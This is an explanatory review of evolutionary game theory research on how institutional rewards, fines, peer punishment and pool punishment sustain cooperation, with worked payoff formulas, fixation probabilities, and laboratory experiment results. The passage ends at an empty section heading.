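# Institutional rewards and punishments that sustain cooperation at the lowest cost

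## How an institution's payments change which behaviour spreads

An institutional incentive is a reward for cooperating, or a fine for failing to, that comes from a central body outside the situation it regulates. Governments, regulators and charities use such incentives where each person does better by leaving the effort to others, although everyone would do better if all made the effort. Economists and biologists call this a social dilemma. Incentives cost money, and some researchers in evolutionary game theory try to work out how little an institution can spend and still keep cooperation common. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the theory in the 1970s, as Traulsen and Hauert recount in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008). It does not require players to reason about one another's plans. Behaviours with high payoffs spread, either because their carriers leave more offspring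 or because other people copy them, and those with low payoffs die out.

Crop burning in northern India is a social dilemma that people have tried to solve with both rewards and punishments. After the rice harvest, a farmer in Punjab can clear the field cheaply by burning the stubble, but the smoke drifts over everyone else. VoxDev's *Reducing air pollution* puts the average cost in lives at $8,000 for each acre burned, compared with about $500 in revenue from an acre of rice. The state relies mainly on punishment. By 5 November 2026, its pollution control board had counted 2,787 fires that season, and the authorities had imposed fines in 914 cases, averaging about 5,000 rupees each, the news agency IANS reported in *Over 2,700 cases of stubble burning recorded in Punjab* (2026). They had collected a little over half of the money. Twelve days later, there had been 6,433 fires and more than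 11.2 million rupees in fines, according to IANS's *Punjab records 6,433 stubble-burning incidents; fines cross Rs 1.12 crore* (2026).

Researchers have also tested rewards. In *Money (Not) to Burn*, Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025) offered farmers in India a payment for clearing their fields without fire. The ordinary contract paid only after someone had checked the field. A second version paid part of the sum upfront and unconditionally, because some farmers were short of cash or doubted they would be paid, and this raised compliance. According to the forum post *New intervention*, the payment was $12 an acre, with a quarter or half of it upfront in the second version.

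The simplest models assume more orderly conditions than those in Punjab. They assume that the institution recognises every cooperator and defector, that each fine or reward arrives in full, and that the money comes from outside the population. A population that has to fund its own enforcement faces a further dilemma over who pays.

### Two games and the payoff gap

Most of the theory is based on two games. In both, a population of N players has i cooperators, and every player is equally likely to meet every other player.

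The donation game has two players. Cooperating costs the actor c and gives the other player b, with b larger than c. A player's payoff depends on both choices:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b − c | −c |
| **Defect** | b | 0 |

Defecting earns c more whatever the other player does, yet two cooperators end up with b − c each and two defectors with nothing. To see how the behaviours fare across a whole population, Duong and Han (2021), in *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations*, average over everyone a player might meet. Among the N − 1 others, a cooperator finds i − 1 cooperators, while a defector finds i of them. The average payoffs are therefore

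cooperator: (i − 1)b/(N − 1) − c

defector: ib/(N − 1)

and subtracting the defector's payoff from the cooperator's gives the payoff gap

δ = −(c + b/(N − 1)).

In this expression, c is the payoff a player gives up by cooperating. The b/(N − 1) term arises because nobody plays against themselves, so a cooperator has one fewer potential benefactor than a defector. This term hardly matters in a large population. With N = 100, b = 2 and c = 1, the last two being the values Duong and Han use in most of their illustrations, the gap is −(1 + 2/99), or about −1.02. That population will serve as the reference case.

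In the public goods game, n players drawn at random form a group. Each cooperator puts c into a common pot, the pot grows by a factor r, and all n members share it equally, including those who put in nothing. The factor r lies between 1 and n. A contributor therefore gets back only r/n of each unit contributed, which is less than the whole, while the group as a whole gains. The other n − 1 members of a cooperator's group include (i − 1)(n − 1)/(N − 1) cooperators on average; for a defector the figure is i(n − 1)/(N − 1). The average payoffs are

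cooperator: (rc/n) × [1 + (i − 1)(n − 1)/(N − 1)] − c

defector: (rc/n) × i(n − 1)/(N − 1)

and the difference simplifies to

δ = −c(1 − r(N − n)/(n(N − 1))).

With groups of five, r = 3, c = 1 and N = 100, this is about −0.42. The dilemma is milder than in the reference case because a contributor gets back three fifths of the contribution.

Neither gap depends on i, the number of cooperators, so a defector is ahead by the same amount whether cooperators are rare or nearly universal. Much of the mathematics depends on this property, which many real dilemmas lack. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (2024) lists some exceptions, including the snowdrift game, in which cooperating can be the better choice when few others do it, and the collective-risk game, in which a group loses heavily if it misses a shared target. Duong, Durbac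 and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*, have since extended the cost analysis to general two-player games and to the collective-risk game.

Suppose the institution spends θ on each person it targets, and each unit spent changes that person's payoff by one unit (an efficiency, a, of 1). A reward raises the cooperator's payoff by θ, and a fine lowers the defector's by θ. Either way, the cooperator's payoff minus the defector's becomes δ + θ, so rewards and fines so far have the same effect on behaviour. In the reference case, cooperators have the advantage once θ exceeds 1.02.

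### How behaviour spreads in very large populations

The older picture of change treats the population as so large that chance averages out. Write x for the fraction who cooperate. The replicator equation says that a behaviour grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff, which for two behaviours reduces to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (cooperator's payoff − defector's payoff).

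The factor x(1 − x) makes change slow when either behaviour is rare, since there are then few people to copy or few left to convert. When the gap is constant, the ratio of cooperators to defectors is multiplied by e raised to the gap in each unit of time. In a very large population, the reference game has a gap of −1, so if half the people cooperate at the start, fewer than 1% still do after five units of time. An incentive of 1.5 raises the gap to +0.5, and from the same start about 92% cooperate after five units.

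In this model, only the sign of the payoff gap determines where the population ends up, while the size of the gap determines how fast it gets there. A behaviour that has disappeared cannot return, so an institution could stop intervening once it had driven out the last defector.

### How behaviour spreads in finite populations

Real populations are finite, and people sometimes copy a neighbour who is doing worse. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, built both facts into a rule that most later work on incentive costs has adopted. At each step two individuals come up at random. One of them compares payoffs with the other and copies the other's behaviour with probability

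1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff difference)),

where the payoff difference is the other's payoff minus one's own. The formula is the Fermi function of statistical physics, hence the name Fermi rule. Equal payoffs give a probability of one half.

The selection intensity β sets how strongly payoffs affect copying. At β = 0, a player copies another with probability 0.5, whatever their payoffs. In the reference case without incentives, a defector who looks at a cooperator switches with probability 0.47 when β is 0.1 and 0.27 when β is 1. When β is 10, the probability is about 0.00004, so almost nobody copies a poorer neighbour. A value of β is meaningful only relative to the units of payoff, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. Duong and Han note that β tends to be specific to a population and that behavioural experiments can estimate it.

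If people only copy each other, eventually everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and nobody different is left to copy. Modellers therefore add mutation, a small chance that someone switches behaviour at random. For simplicity, they usually assume mutation is so rare that each new behaviour either dies out or takes over before the next mutation occurs. The population then stays in one uniform state for a long time and occasionally flips to the other. A cooperation level of 90% in such a model means that the population spends 90% of its time with everyone cooperating, not that 90% of people cooperate at any given time.

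How often the flips happen depends on the fixation probability, the chance that one newcomer's behaviour takes over the whole population. Under the Fermi rule, whatever the current mix, a step that loses a cooperator is e^(−βg) times as likely as a step that gains one, where g is the payoff gap with the incentive included. Because g is constant, the chances add up to a closed formula. As Traulsen and colleagues found, and as Traulsen and Hauert derive step by step, a lone cooperator among defectors takes over with probability

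(1 − e^(−βg)) / (1 − e^(−βgN)).

For a lone defector among cooperators, g changes sign. If the gap is zero the probability is simply 1/N, since every member of the population is then equally likely to be the one whose behaviour ends up everywhere. The formula gives the following values for the reference case with β = 0.1:

| Incentive θ | Gap with incentive | A lone cooperator takes over | A lone defector takes over | Share of time with everyone cooperating |
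|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.02 | 0.0004% | 9.7% | 0.004% |
| 1.02 | 0 | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.48 | 4.7% | 0.04% | 99.1% |

Even in the bottom row, a lone cooperator fails to take over the population more than 95% of the time. The incentive raises the probability that a defector copies a cooperator to only about 0.51. But this small advantage applies at every step from one cooperator to a hundred, and it also works against lone defectors, so a lone cooperator is over a hundred times as likely to take over as a lone defector. These figures depend heavily on selection intensity. With β = 1 and no incentive, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is below one in 10^44, and a lone defector's is about 64%.

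The two descriptions converge as the population size N grows. Random fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√N, and under weak selection the remaining dynamics follow the replicator equation, apart from a change in the unit of time. Traulsen and Hauert show this with a simulation in which a fifth of the population starts with the higher-payoff behaviour. With 10,000 individuals, nearly every run follows the same path, whereas with 100 the runs soon scatter widely.

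The practical difference for an institution is that mutation keeps reintroducing defectors in the finite-population model, so its work never ends. Its expected cost depends on how long the population stays mixed each time it leaves a uniform state, in which everyone cooperates or everyone defects.

### Two ways of counting what the institution spends

A reward and a fine of equal size have the same effect on behaviour, but they do not cost the institution the same, because the total depends on how many people it has to reward or punish. *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015) borrows an example from the sociologist Pamela Oliver. An arts fund that needs gifts from only 5% of the public can print the donors' names in a programme, but it would be absurd to punish the other 95%. Modellers have two conventions for expressing the institution's cost.

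In Duong and Han's models, the institution pays θ per target each round. With i cooperators in a population of N, rewarding every cooperator costs iθ and punishing every defector costs (N − i)θ. If 90 members of a population of 100 cooperate, rewards cost 90θ and punishments cost 10θ. The models count the cost of imposing a fine but no income from it. Conservation payments have this per-target form. In western Uganda, a local non-profit offered forest owners $28 a year for each hectare they left standing. Over two years, villages with the offer lost 4.2% of their trees and villages without it lost 9.1%, according to Inside Climate News' *Paying People to Not Cut Down Trees Pays Off, Study Finds*. Most trees survived in the unpaid villages too, and a per-target reward goes to everyone who cooperates, including those who would have done so without payment.

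Chen and colleagues instead give each group of n players a fixed pot. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2019), in *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation*, write its size as nu, where u is the budget per head. (Chen and colleagues call the same quantity δ, which has nothing to do with the payoff gap.) If the pot goes on rewards, the cooperators in the group divide it equally; if it goes on punishment, the defectors share the damage equally. A single cooperator in a group of five collects the whole 5u, while five cooperators get u each. Averaged over all the groups that can form when a fraction x of a very large population cooperates, the reward per cooperator is

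u(1 − (1 − x)^n)/x

and the fine per defector is

u(1 − x^n)/(1 − x).

In groups of five where 10% of people cooperate, a reward is worth about 4.1u to each cooperator, while a fine costs each defector about 1.1u. When 90% cooperate, the reward is worth about 1.1u and the fine costs about 4.1u.

Per-target accounting fixes the strength of the incentive and lets the total cost vary with the number of targets. Comparing reward with punishment therefore requires adding up the number of targets over all the time the population spends at each mix of cooperators and defectors. With a fixed budget per round, the strength of the incentive varies instead, so the comparison depends on how quickly each instrument moves the population towards cooperation, and whether it can do so at all from the starting mix. A conclusion reached under one convention may not hold under the other. The published comparisons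 also tend to differ in their dynamics. Duong and Han, for example, combine per-target payments with the Fermi rule and recurring mutation, while Wang and colleagues combine a fixed budget with the replicator equation, in which defectors never return once they have disappeared.

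## Peer punishment, pool punishment and those who refuse to fund either

Both ways of counting an institution's spending leave open who provides the money. Fishers or herders with no outside authority must fund enforcement themselves, which makes enforcement another public good. Everyone gains when fines deter defectors, including people who paid nothing towards the fining. A person who cooperates but leaves enforcement to others is a second-order free rider. If these free riders earn more than the people who pay, others copy them, enforcement declines and defection returns. Fining them as well raises the same problem, since somebody has to pay for those fines too.

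A population can fund enforcement in two ways. Under peer punishment, individuals pay after the game to reduce the payoff of each defector in their group. Under pool punishment, they pay before the game into a fund for punishing defectors. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compares the two in a single model. It treats the pool as a rudimentary institution and likens it to hiring an enforcer, as many small societies do, and to the self-financed arrangements that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described for mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries.

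### What each behaviour earns

The model changes the public goods game in two ways. A contribution of c, multiplied by r, goes only to the other participants, so contributors get nothing back from their own money and give up the full c. Nobody has to take part, either: a player can stay out and earn a fixed income σ instead. The population has N members, and random groups of n get the chance to play. Each participant receives

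share = rc × (contributors among the other participants) / (number of other participants)

and the five behaviours then earn:

| Behaviour | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperator | share − c |
| Defector | share − f × (peer punishers) − B × (pool punishers) |
| Peer punisher | share − c − k × (defectors) |
| Pool punisher | share − c − G |
| Non-participant | σ |

Here f is the fine that one peer punisher imposes on one defector, and k is the cost of imposing it. G is the levy that each pool punisher pays in advance, and B is the amount each pool punisher adds to every offender's fine. All counts refer to the player's own group. If only one player volunteers, no game takes place and that player earns σ.

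If all the defectors have gone, a peer punisher has nobody to punish and earns share − c, the same as a plain cooperator. A lone cooperator among peer punishers therefore has a 1/N chance of taking over the population. Nobody can tell the two types apart, because everyone contributes and nobody punishes, so the number of punishers can drift down unnoticed until defectors can enter at little risk.

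If the pool fines only defectors, a pool punisher earns G less than a plain cooperator however many defectors the group contains, so selection works against pool punishment from the start. But because pool punishers pay in advance, the pool can identify those who haven't paid even when there are no defectors. If it fines them too, plain cooperators and peer punishers each lose B for every pool punisher in their group, just as defectors do. In their main example, Sigmund and colleagues set both G and B at 0.7 and use groups of five. A lone cooperator among four pool punishers then saves the levy of 0.7 but loses 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 in fines.

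### The option to stay out

Fines can protect a regime of punishers, but they do not explain how it begins. A lone punisher in a population of defectors pays for both the contribution and the enforcement, gets nothing back, and barely lowers the average defector's payoff. *Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) shows that the option to stay out can solve this problem. The outside income σ must be more than participants earn when all defect, which is zero, and less than they earn when all contribute, which is (r − 1)c, or (r − 1)c − G if they also fund a pool.

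Under these conditions the population cycles. Defectors do best when everyone contributes, but once everyone defects, people who stay out do better. When nearly everyone stays out, the few groups that form are small, and two contributors who meet earn (r − 1)c each, which is more than σ. The first contributor to appear has no partner and earns σ like the rest, so the next change is as likely to remove this person as to add a second contributor. Contributing therefore spreads from half of all such newcomers. Sigmund and colleagues calculate that, if imitation is strong and nobody punishes, the population spends a quarter of its time cooperating, a quarter defecting and half staying out.

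Punishers can also take hold when most people stay out, because few defectors are around. In Hauert and colleagues' main example, N is 100, groups have five members, r is 3, σ is 1, and a fine of 1 costs a peer punisher 0.3. The population consists of peer punishers 72% of the time, plain cooperators 14%, people who stay out 9%, and defectors 5%. When participation is compulsory, it consists of defectors all the time.

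In this model, punishers do worse if they also fine people for staying out. They then predominate only 40% of the time, because a lone punisher entering the population must pay to fine nearly everybody. The argument also applies only to joint efforts that people can opt out of, and Hauert and colleagues give preserving the climate as an example where they cannot.

### Pool punishers against peer punishers

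To compare the two kinds of punisher exactly, Sigmund and colleagues make the usual assumption that mutation is very rare, so at most two behaviours are present at once. They also assume imitation is so strong that players always copy behaviours with higher payoffs and never those with lower payoffs. Their formulas give the following shares of time for a population of 100, with cooperators, defectors and non-participants available in every case.

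| Punishers available | Are second-order free riders fined? | Cooperators | Defectors | Non-participants | Peer punishers | Pool punishers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | No | 29% | 29% | 29% | – | 14% |
| Pool | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 100% |
| Peer | Yes or no | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 94.4% | – |
| Both | No | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.2% | 94.7% | 0.3% |
| Both | Yes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

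A punishment pool that doesn't fine cooperators who contribute nothing to it does poorly, because the first such cooperator to appear among the pool punishers takes over. Peer punishers last much longer, since a cooperator who appears among them has only a 1 in 100 chance of taking over. Fining cooperators who fail to punish makes no difference to peer punishers. Others can notice that failure only when the group includes a defector, and mutation is so rare here that defectors, cooperators and peer punishers are never all present at once.

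When peer and pool punishers compete and the pool fines everyone who has not paid, pool punishers eventually take over, though they never displace peer punishers directly. A lone pool punisher among peer punishers pays 0.7 and costs each of them only about 0.03 on average, so it disappears. But peer punishers eventually give way to plain cooperators by drift. Defectors then exploit the cooperators, people withdraw, and the population is equally likely to move next to cooperators, peer punishers or pool punishers. Sooner or later it reaches pool punishers, and it stays there because no single newcomer can displace them.

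With pool punishment, "efficiency is traded for stability", as Sigmund and colleagues put it. With r = 3 and c = 1, people earn 2 each when everyone contributes, against 1 for staying out. A levy of 0.7 reduces the 2 to 1.3, which removes 70% of the gain from taking part. Contributors owe it every round, even when nobody has defected for generations. If the levy were above 1, people would do better to stay out, and the pool would never form.

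An external institution that spends money only when it fines a defector spends nothing in the same all-cooperating population. It can remain inactive until someone defects because it will punish regardless of what its members earn. A punishment pool has to keep collecting contributions, partly to fund enforcement and partly because payment is the only evidence of who supports it.

Pool punishment is more stable than peer punishment even when random experimentation by players (mutation) is not extremely rare. In simulations by Sigmund and colleagues, cooperation under peer punishment collapsed once players tried random behaviours about 1% of the time, and most of them then stayed out. Pool punishment with fines for those who didn't pay into the pool survived much more experimentation. The model does not cover how people set up the pool or who supervises those running it.

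### Enforcement among neighbours

In these models everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If people deal only with their neighbours, a pool may survive without fining plain cooperators. Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc (2011), in *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment*, placed players on a square grid, where each belonged to five overlapping groups of five and copied only adjacent players. A defector paid a fixed fine in any group with at least one pool punisher, and plain cooperators paid no fines.

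Where cooperators border pool punishers on this grid, the cooperators advance, as expected from their higher payoff. But when r is low, cooperators cannot hold off defectors alone. With r = 2 and a levy of 0.01 in each group, a moderate fine lets clusters of pool punishers survive among defectors who have already wiped out the cooperators. A somewhat higher fine lets the pool punishers fill the grid.

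Raising the fine further hurts the pool punishers because defectors become too weak to eliminate the cooperators, who then spread into the pool punishers' territory. The three behaviours then replace one another in an endless cycle. This cycle may not appear in small simulations. With a levy of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, pool punishers took over a grid 390 cells wide that started from a random mix, even though the cycle was the more stable outcome. Szolnoki and colleagues recommend a grid more than 1,500 cells wide for a reliable result from a random start.

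Perc, one of the three, reached a different conclusion a year later in *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012). In this model, the fines apply across the whole grid, whether or not a pool punisher is nearby. Pool punishers pay a levy of 1, defectors pay a full fine and plain cooperators pay some fraction of it. Because location no longer matters, pool punishers beat plain cooperators exactly when the cooperators' fine exceeds the levy. If plain cooperators pay half the full fine, the threshold is a full fine of 2. In Perc's simulations with r = 4, pool punishers disappeared when the full fine was 1.99, and plain cooperators disappeared when it was 2.01.

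Perc also checks whether the fund can cover its costs, assuming that each unit of fine costs it one unit to impose. The fund stays solvent only where plain cooperators have died out, but it can withstand many defectors, up to half of the grid in favourable conditions. With a levy of 1 and a fine of 2, the limit would be a third, because fining each defector takes the levies of two pool punishers.

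The two models differ in whom enforcement protects. In the earlier one, a pool punisher's contribution deters defectors only in that player's own groups, so cooperators elsewhere are not protected by it. In Perc's, cooperators everywhere get the full benefit of the fines, which makes it more attractive to leave the levy to others. Szolnoki and colleagues also do not require the levies to cover the cost of the fines. Their exception therefore seems to apply to local arrangements, such as a guard who protects only the fields of those who pay, while an institution that protects everyone still has to make everyone pay.

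### Starting a pool with a reward fund

In the model of Sigmund and colleagues, pool punishers start to spread because chance can bring a few contributors together in a finite population. Sasaki, Uchida and Chen (2015) report in *Voluntary rewards mediate the evolution of pool punishment* that this does not work in a very large population. They use the replicator equation and a public goods game in which contributors share in the returns from their own money. Pool punishers who start out rare stay rare, even when players can stay out of the game and cooperators who don't fund the pool are fined. As the population cycles through cooperating, defecting and staying out, the punishers' average growth rate is negative because they pay the levy and get nothing extra for it.

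Sasaki and colleagues add rewarders to the model, who each contribute 1 to a reward fund that an outside source doubles. The fund is shared among everyone who contributes to the public good, with pool punishers getting a double share. Each pool punisher pays a levy of only 0.1 and adds 0.16 to the fine on every defector and plain cooperator in the group. The simulation with compulsory participation starts with 40% cooperators, 30% defectors, 30% rewarders and one pool punisher in 10,000.

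At first the cooperators, defectors and rewarders rise and fall in turn. The bonus lets the pool punishers spread during these cycles, and their fines reduce the number of plain cooperators. The pool punishers also earn more than the rewarders, who pay a larger contribution for a smaller share. In the end everyone funds the pool, and the reward fund disappears because nobody is left to pay into it. A defector in this final state would save 0.5 (a net 0.4 on the contribution and 0.1 on the levy) but face fines of 0.64.

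The outside source therefore has to pay only during the transition, while the population itself pays the standing levy. Sasaki and colleagues compare this to time-limited subsidies for green cars. The scheme also works when people can stay out, but it depends on the pool fining plain cooperators. Without those fines, the pool punishers succeed only temporarily and the cycles resume. If people can stay out, there are then long periods when almost nobody takes part.

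Fining non-payers through a pool presupposes that people already see non-payment as an offence, and how they come to see it that way is not obvious. *Evolution of sanctioning systems and opting out of games of life* (Sasaki, Uchida and colleagues, 2014) suggests that they do so through a reasoning error. People who know that offenders get punished tend to infer that anyone who gets punished must have offended, so early, arbitrary punishments could create the rule they appear to enforce. This is a conjecture without a formal model.

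### When punishing pays for itself

In all of these models, enforcement leaves the enforcer worse off. Roberts (2013) argues in *When Punishment Pays* that punishing can be profitable in small groups that meet repeatedly, because a defector who keeps being fined may start to contribute, and the punisher then benefits from those contributions.

In the standard public goods game, a contribution of 1 brings every member of the group r/n, at a net cost of 1 − r/n to the contributor. Suppose a defector responds to a fine of f by contributing until the net cost of contributing matches the fine. That takes f/(1 − r/n) contributions, each worth r/n to the punisher, so the fine earns the punisher

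f × r/(n − r).

If this exceeds k, the cost of imposing the fine, punishing produces a net gain. Many laboratory experiments use groups of about three, double the pot and let people spend 1 to fine someone 3. The formula then gives a return of 6 for every unit spent. Even if imposing a fine costs as much as the fine itself, the return is 2.

Roberts tested this in simulations of ten linked populations of 3,000, starting with nobody cooperating or punishing. Groups of three played 20 rounds together. Cooperation settled at about 94%, and 51% of the players were punishers. When defectors did not respond to fines, cooperation stayed at about 1% and almost nobody punished. Four rounds produced nearly the full effect, but a single round produced only 12% cooperation.

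Second-order free riders survive in this model because a second punisher adds little once one group member has made a defector cooperate. But they no longer cause enforcement to collapse, because if they become too common, many groups have no punisher and becoming one is advantageous.

The argument depends on how defectors respond to fines. In the main simulations, every defector starts contributing after losing enough to fines, and a stubborn type that ignores fines cannot evolve. Larger groups also need higher returns on contributions. When a fine takes away three times what it costs to impose, the factor r by which contributions are multiplied must exceed n/4, where n is the group size, so a group of 20 would need a factor above five.

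An enforcement scheme that funds itself may still leave the population worse off. In the simulations, cooperation reached 96% even when the pot did not grow, so that each contribution gave the group exactly what it cost the contributor. Punishers profited by making others contribute, but the group gained nothing overall from the contributions and lost what it spent on punishment.

### Paying or punishing the enforcers

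An outside institution can also work through enforcers already in the population. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-player game with cooperators, defectors, peer punishers and peer rewarders. Peer rewarders give up some of their own payoff to raise that of anyone who cooperates with them. The institution can pay or fine any combination of the four types.

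In a very large population where everyone meets everyone, a peer punisher earns a cooperator's payoff minus k times the fraction of defectors, while a peer rewarder earns that payoff minus k times the fraction of non-defectors. Peer rewarding therefore reduces a player's payoff most when everyone cooperates, which is when peer punishment doesn't reduce it at all.

Once the defectors have gone, peer punishers and cooperators earn the same, so any bonus paid only to punishers, however small, gives them an advantage. The fixation formula from the previous section shows that, in a population of N = 100 with a selection intensity of 0.1, a bonus of 0.5 cuts a lone cooperator's chance of replacing the punishers from 1% to about 0.035%. But the institution would have to pay the bonus to every punisher in every round, with or without defectors, so it would take on a standing cost much like the pool's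 levy.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated the four behaviours on a grid of 100 by 100 players, each of whom played four neighbours. Two cooperators earned 3 each and two defectors earned 1 each, while a defector who met a cooperator earned 5 and the cooperator earned 0. The institution spent 1 on each player it targeted. When peer incentives cost 0.6 and had an effect of 1 or less, defection took over regardless of what the institution did. The institution's choice of target mattered only when peer incentives had a much stronger effect of 3.

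In that case, paying both peer punishers and peer rewarders produced the most cooperation of any subsidy, and paying peer punishers alone also did well. Paying plain cooperators did no better than having no institution. Adding plain cooperators to a scheme that already paid enforcers lowered cooperation, because it reduced the enforcers' advantage over people who do not enforce.

Paying plain cooperators may have worked poorly as much because the payment was too small as because of who received it. A defector gains 2 by exploiting a cooperator, so a payment of 1 does not close the gap. When Nguyen and colleagues analysed a very large population in which a payment of 1 to plain cooperators exactly cancelled the defectors' advantage, almost every starting mix moved towards cooperation. Their grid results are therefore most relevant to an institution that cannot afford to make cooperation profitable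 through direct payments. That institution does better to pay people who already enforce cooperation.

If the institution uses fines instead, defectors are the only useful target, and fining them alone preserved the most cooperation. Even so, at a peer cost of 0.6 and an effect of 3, the share of players cooperating in some form fell from three quarters to under a quarter. As in the two-behaviour games, fining defectors 1 has the same effect on behaviour as paying 1 to every cooperating type, of which there are three here. Paying the enforcers alone did better than paying all three, so it should also do better than fining defectors.

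Institutions sometimes punish enforcers, for example when they treat private punishment as vigilantism. In the model, fining peer punishers, alone or together with peer rewarders, brought cooperation close to zero, below the level with no institution. The fines hit cooperators and removed the threat that had deterred defectors. Fining defectors as well only partly offset the loss of cooperation. When the institution fined defectors and peer rewarders, the surviving peer punishers sustained roughly twice as much cooperation as peer rewarders did when it fined defectors and peer punishers.

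The ranking changes if the aim is to maximize total payoff after deducting the institution's spending. A peer punisher and the target both lose money, whereas a peer reward raises total payoff whenever it is worth more to the recipient than it costs the giver. Fining peer rewarders reduced this net payoff about twice as much as fining peer punishers did.

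## Experiments on how people fund and respond to enforcement

Economists and psychologists have tested peer and pool punishment in the laboratory, mostly with anonymous volunteers who play for real money. Unlike the players in the models, these volunteers can punish out of anger, and they can anticipate how others will react instead of copying whoever earns most.

### Peer punishment

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, put 112 students in groups of four. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and could pay any number of them into a pot, and each token paid in earned every member 0.4. The students played ten rounds under these rules and another ten in which they could also see each other's contributions and buy punishment points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token,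 five cost 9 and ten cost 30. If one member contributed nothing and the other three contributed everything, the defector earned 44 tokens, and a punisher could take away 4.4 of them by spending 1.

Some students stayed in the same group for all ten rounds, while others joined a new random group each time. They made the following average contributions, out of 20:

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
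|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Roberts argues that punishers profit from the later contributions of those they punish. This cannot explain the results for new groups, because the students were unlikely to meet the same people again. Students behaved much the same in extra sessions where nobody met twice, and they punished even in the last round. Fehr and Gächter think students punished out of anger. They asked other students to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens when the rest of the group had contributed 14 to 18. These students rated their anger at 5.7 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7.

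In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Groups that kept the same members earned more with punishment by the fourth round, and about 20% more in the last. Groups whose members changed took nine rounds to earn more with punishment, and their gain in the last round was about 10%.

Given these early losses, people might avoid a group that punishes. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in 2006 with 84 people in groups of 12. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose between a setting with sanctions and one without, then played a public goods game with those who had made the same choice. Where sanctions were available, each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues later repeated the experiment in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning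 institutions revisited* (2023).

Only 37% of participants chose sanctions in the first round, and in the early rounds they earned less than the others, 36.7 tokens a round compared with 42.6. By the last round, 93% chose sanctions. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens and earned 51.4, while the few who did not choose sanctions contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9.

Lo Iacono and colleagues ran the same experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories, and the original findings held up in five. In Oxford only 64% chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw people who chose sanctions did not earn statistically significantly more than those who did not. Depending on the laboratory, only 16% to 30% of high contributors punished low contributors. Most high contributors were therefore second-order free riders, but enforcement survived, similar to Roberts's simulations,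 where one punisher in a small group was often enough.

Peer punishment can raise or lower a group's earnings. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20), length (1 to 30 rounds) and the price of punishment. Its 7,100 participants played under 360 combinations of these features. In the first wave of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of the maximum but lowered earnings by 11%, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody does. In the second wave, which repeated each combination 8 to 12 times, the effect on earnings ranged from a 44% loss to a 29% gain.

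Whether people could chat was by far the best predictor of how well a group did with punishment. Longer games made punishment more effective only when people could chat. This is hard to reconcile with Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, which improved over time even though their members could not talk. But part of that improvement was measured against groups without punishment, whose contributions were collapsing.

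### Paying for punishment in advance

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the model of Sigmund and colleagues on 100 people in fixed groups of five. In each round a player could stay out and receive €0.40, or join the game and contribute either €0.50 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.1 and divided it equally among those who had joined. Peer punishers paid €0.50 for each €1 fine they imposed on another player. Pool punishers paid €0.50 in advance to the "police", and each offender then lost €1 for every player who had paid.

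After practice games, each group played 25 rounds. Only defectors faced fines in the first ten rounds. From round 11, contributors who did not pay for punishment faced the same fines as defectors. Six groups could use only peer punishment, six only pool punishment, and eight both.

In groups with only pool punishment, players rarely paid for the police when only defectors faced fines. Once second-order free riders faced fines too, a majority paid in 83% of the last ten rounds. In groups with both pool and peer punishment, the majority chose pool punishment in 87.5% of those rounds and never chose peer punishment. With so few groups, only the 87.5% figure is statistically distinguishable from 50%. In groups with only peer punishment, the majority used it in 27% of the last ten rounds, and fining second-order free riders made no significant difference to cooperation or earnings.

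In the groups with only pool punishment, extending the fines to second-order free riders (players who contribute but don't pay for punishment) reduced defection but cut earnings by about a third, to roughly €0.51 per person per round. Each player earns €1.05 if everyone contributes and nobody pays for punishment, but €0.55 if everyone also pays for it, which is only €0.15 more than by staying out. Yet a player who stopped paying while the other four continued would save €0.50 and lose €4 in fines.

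These results largely agree with the model, except that players used peer punishment less than it predicts. When peer punishment is the only form available, the model predicts that most players will punish, but this did not happen in the experiment. When both forms are available and only defectors face fines, the model predicts that nearly everyone will be a peer punisher and almost nobody a pool punisher. In the experiment, pool punishment was slightly more common than peer punishment. Both comparisons probably undercount peer punishers, since someone willing to punish has no reason to do so when nobody defects.

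Traulsen and colleagues imposed the fines on second-order free riders without a vote by the players. People may not choose such fines for themselves. In an experiment by Hilbe and colleagues, participants could move between pools with and without these fines. They tended to prefer the pools without them, especially early on, according to *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders* (Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu, 2017).

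### Whom to punish first when money is short

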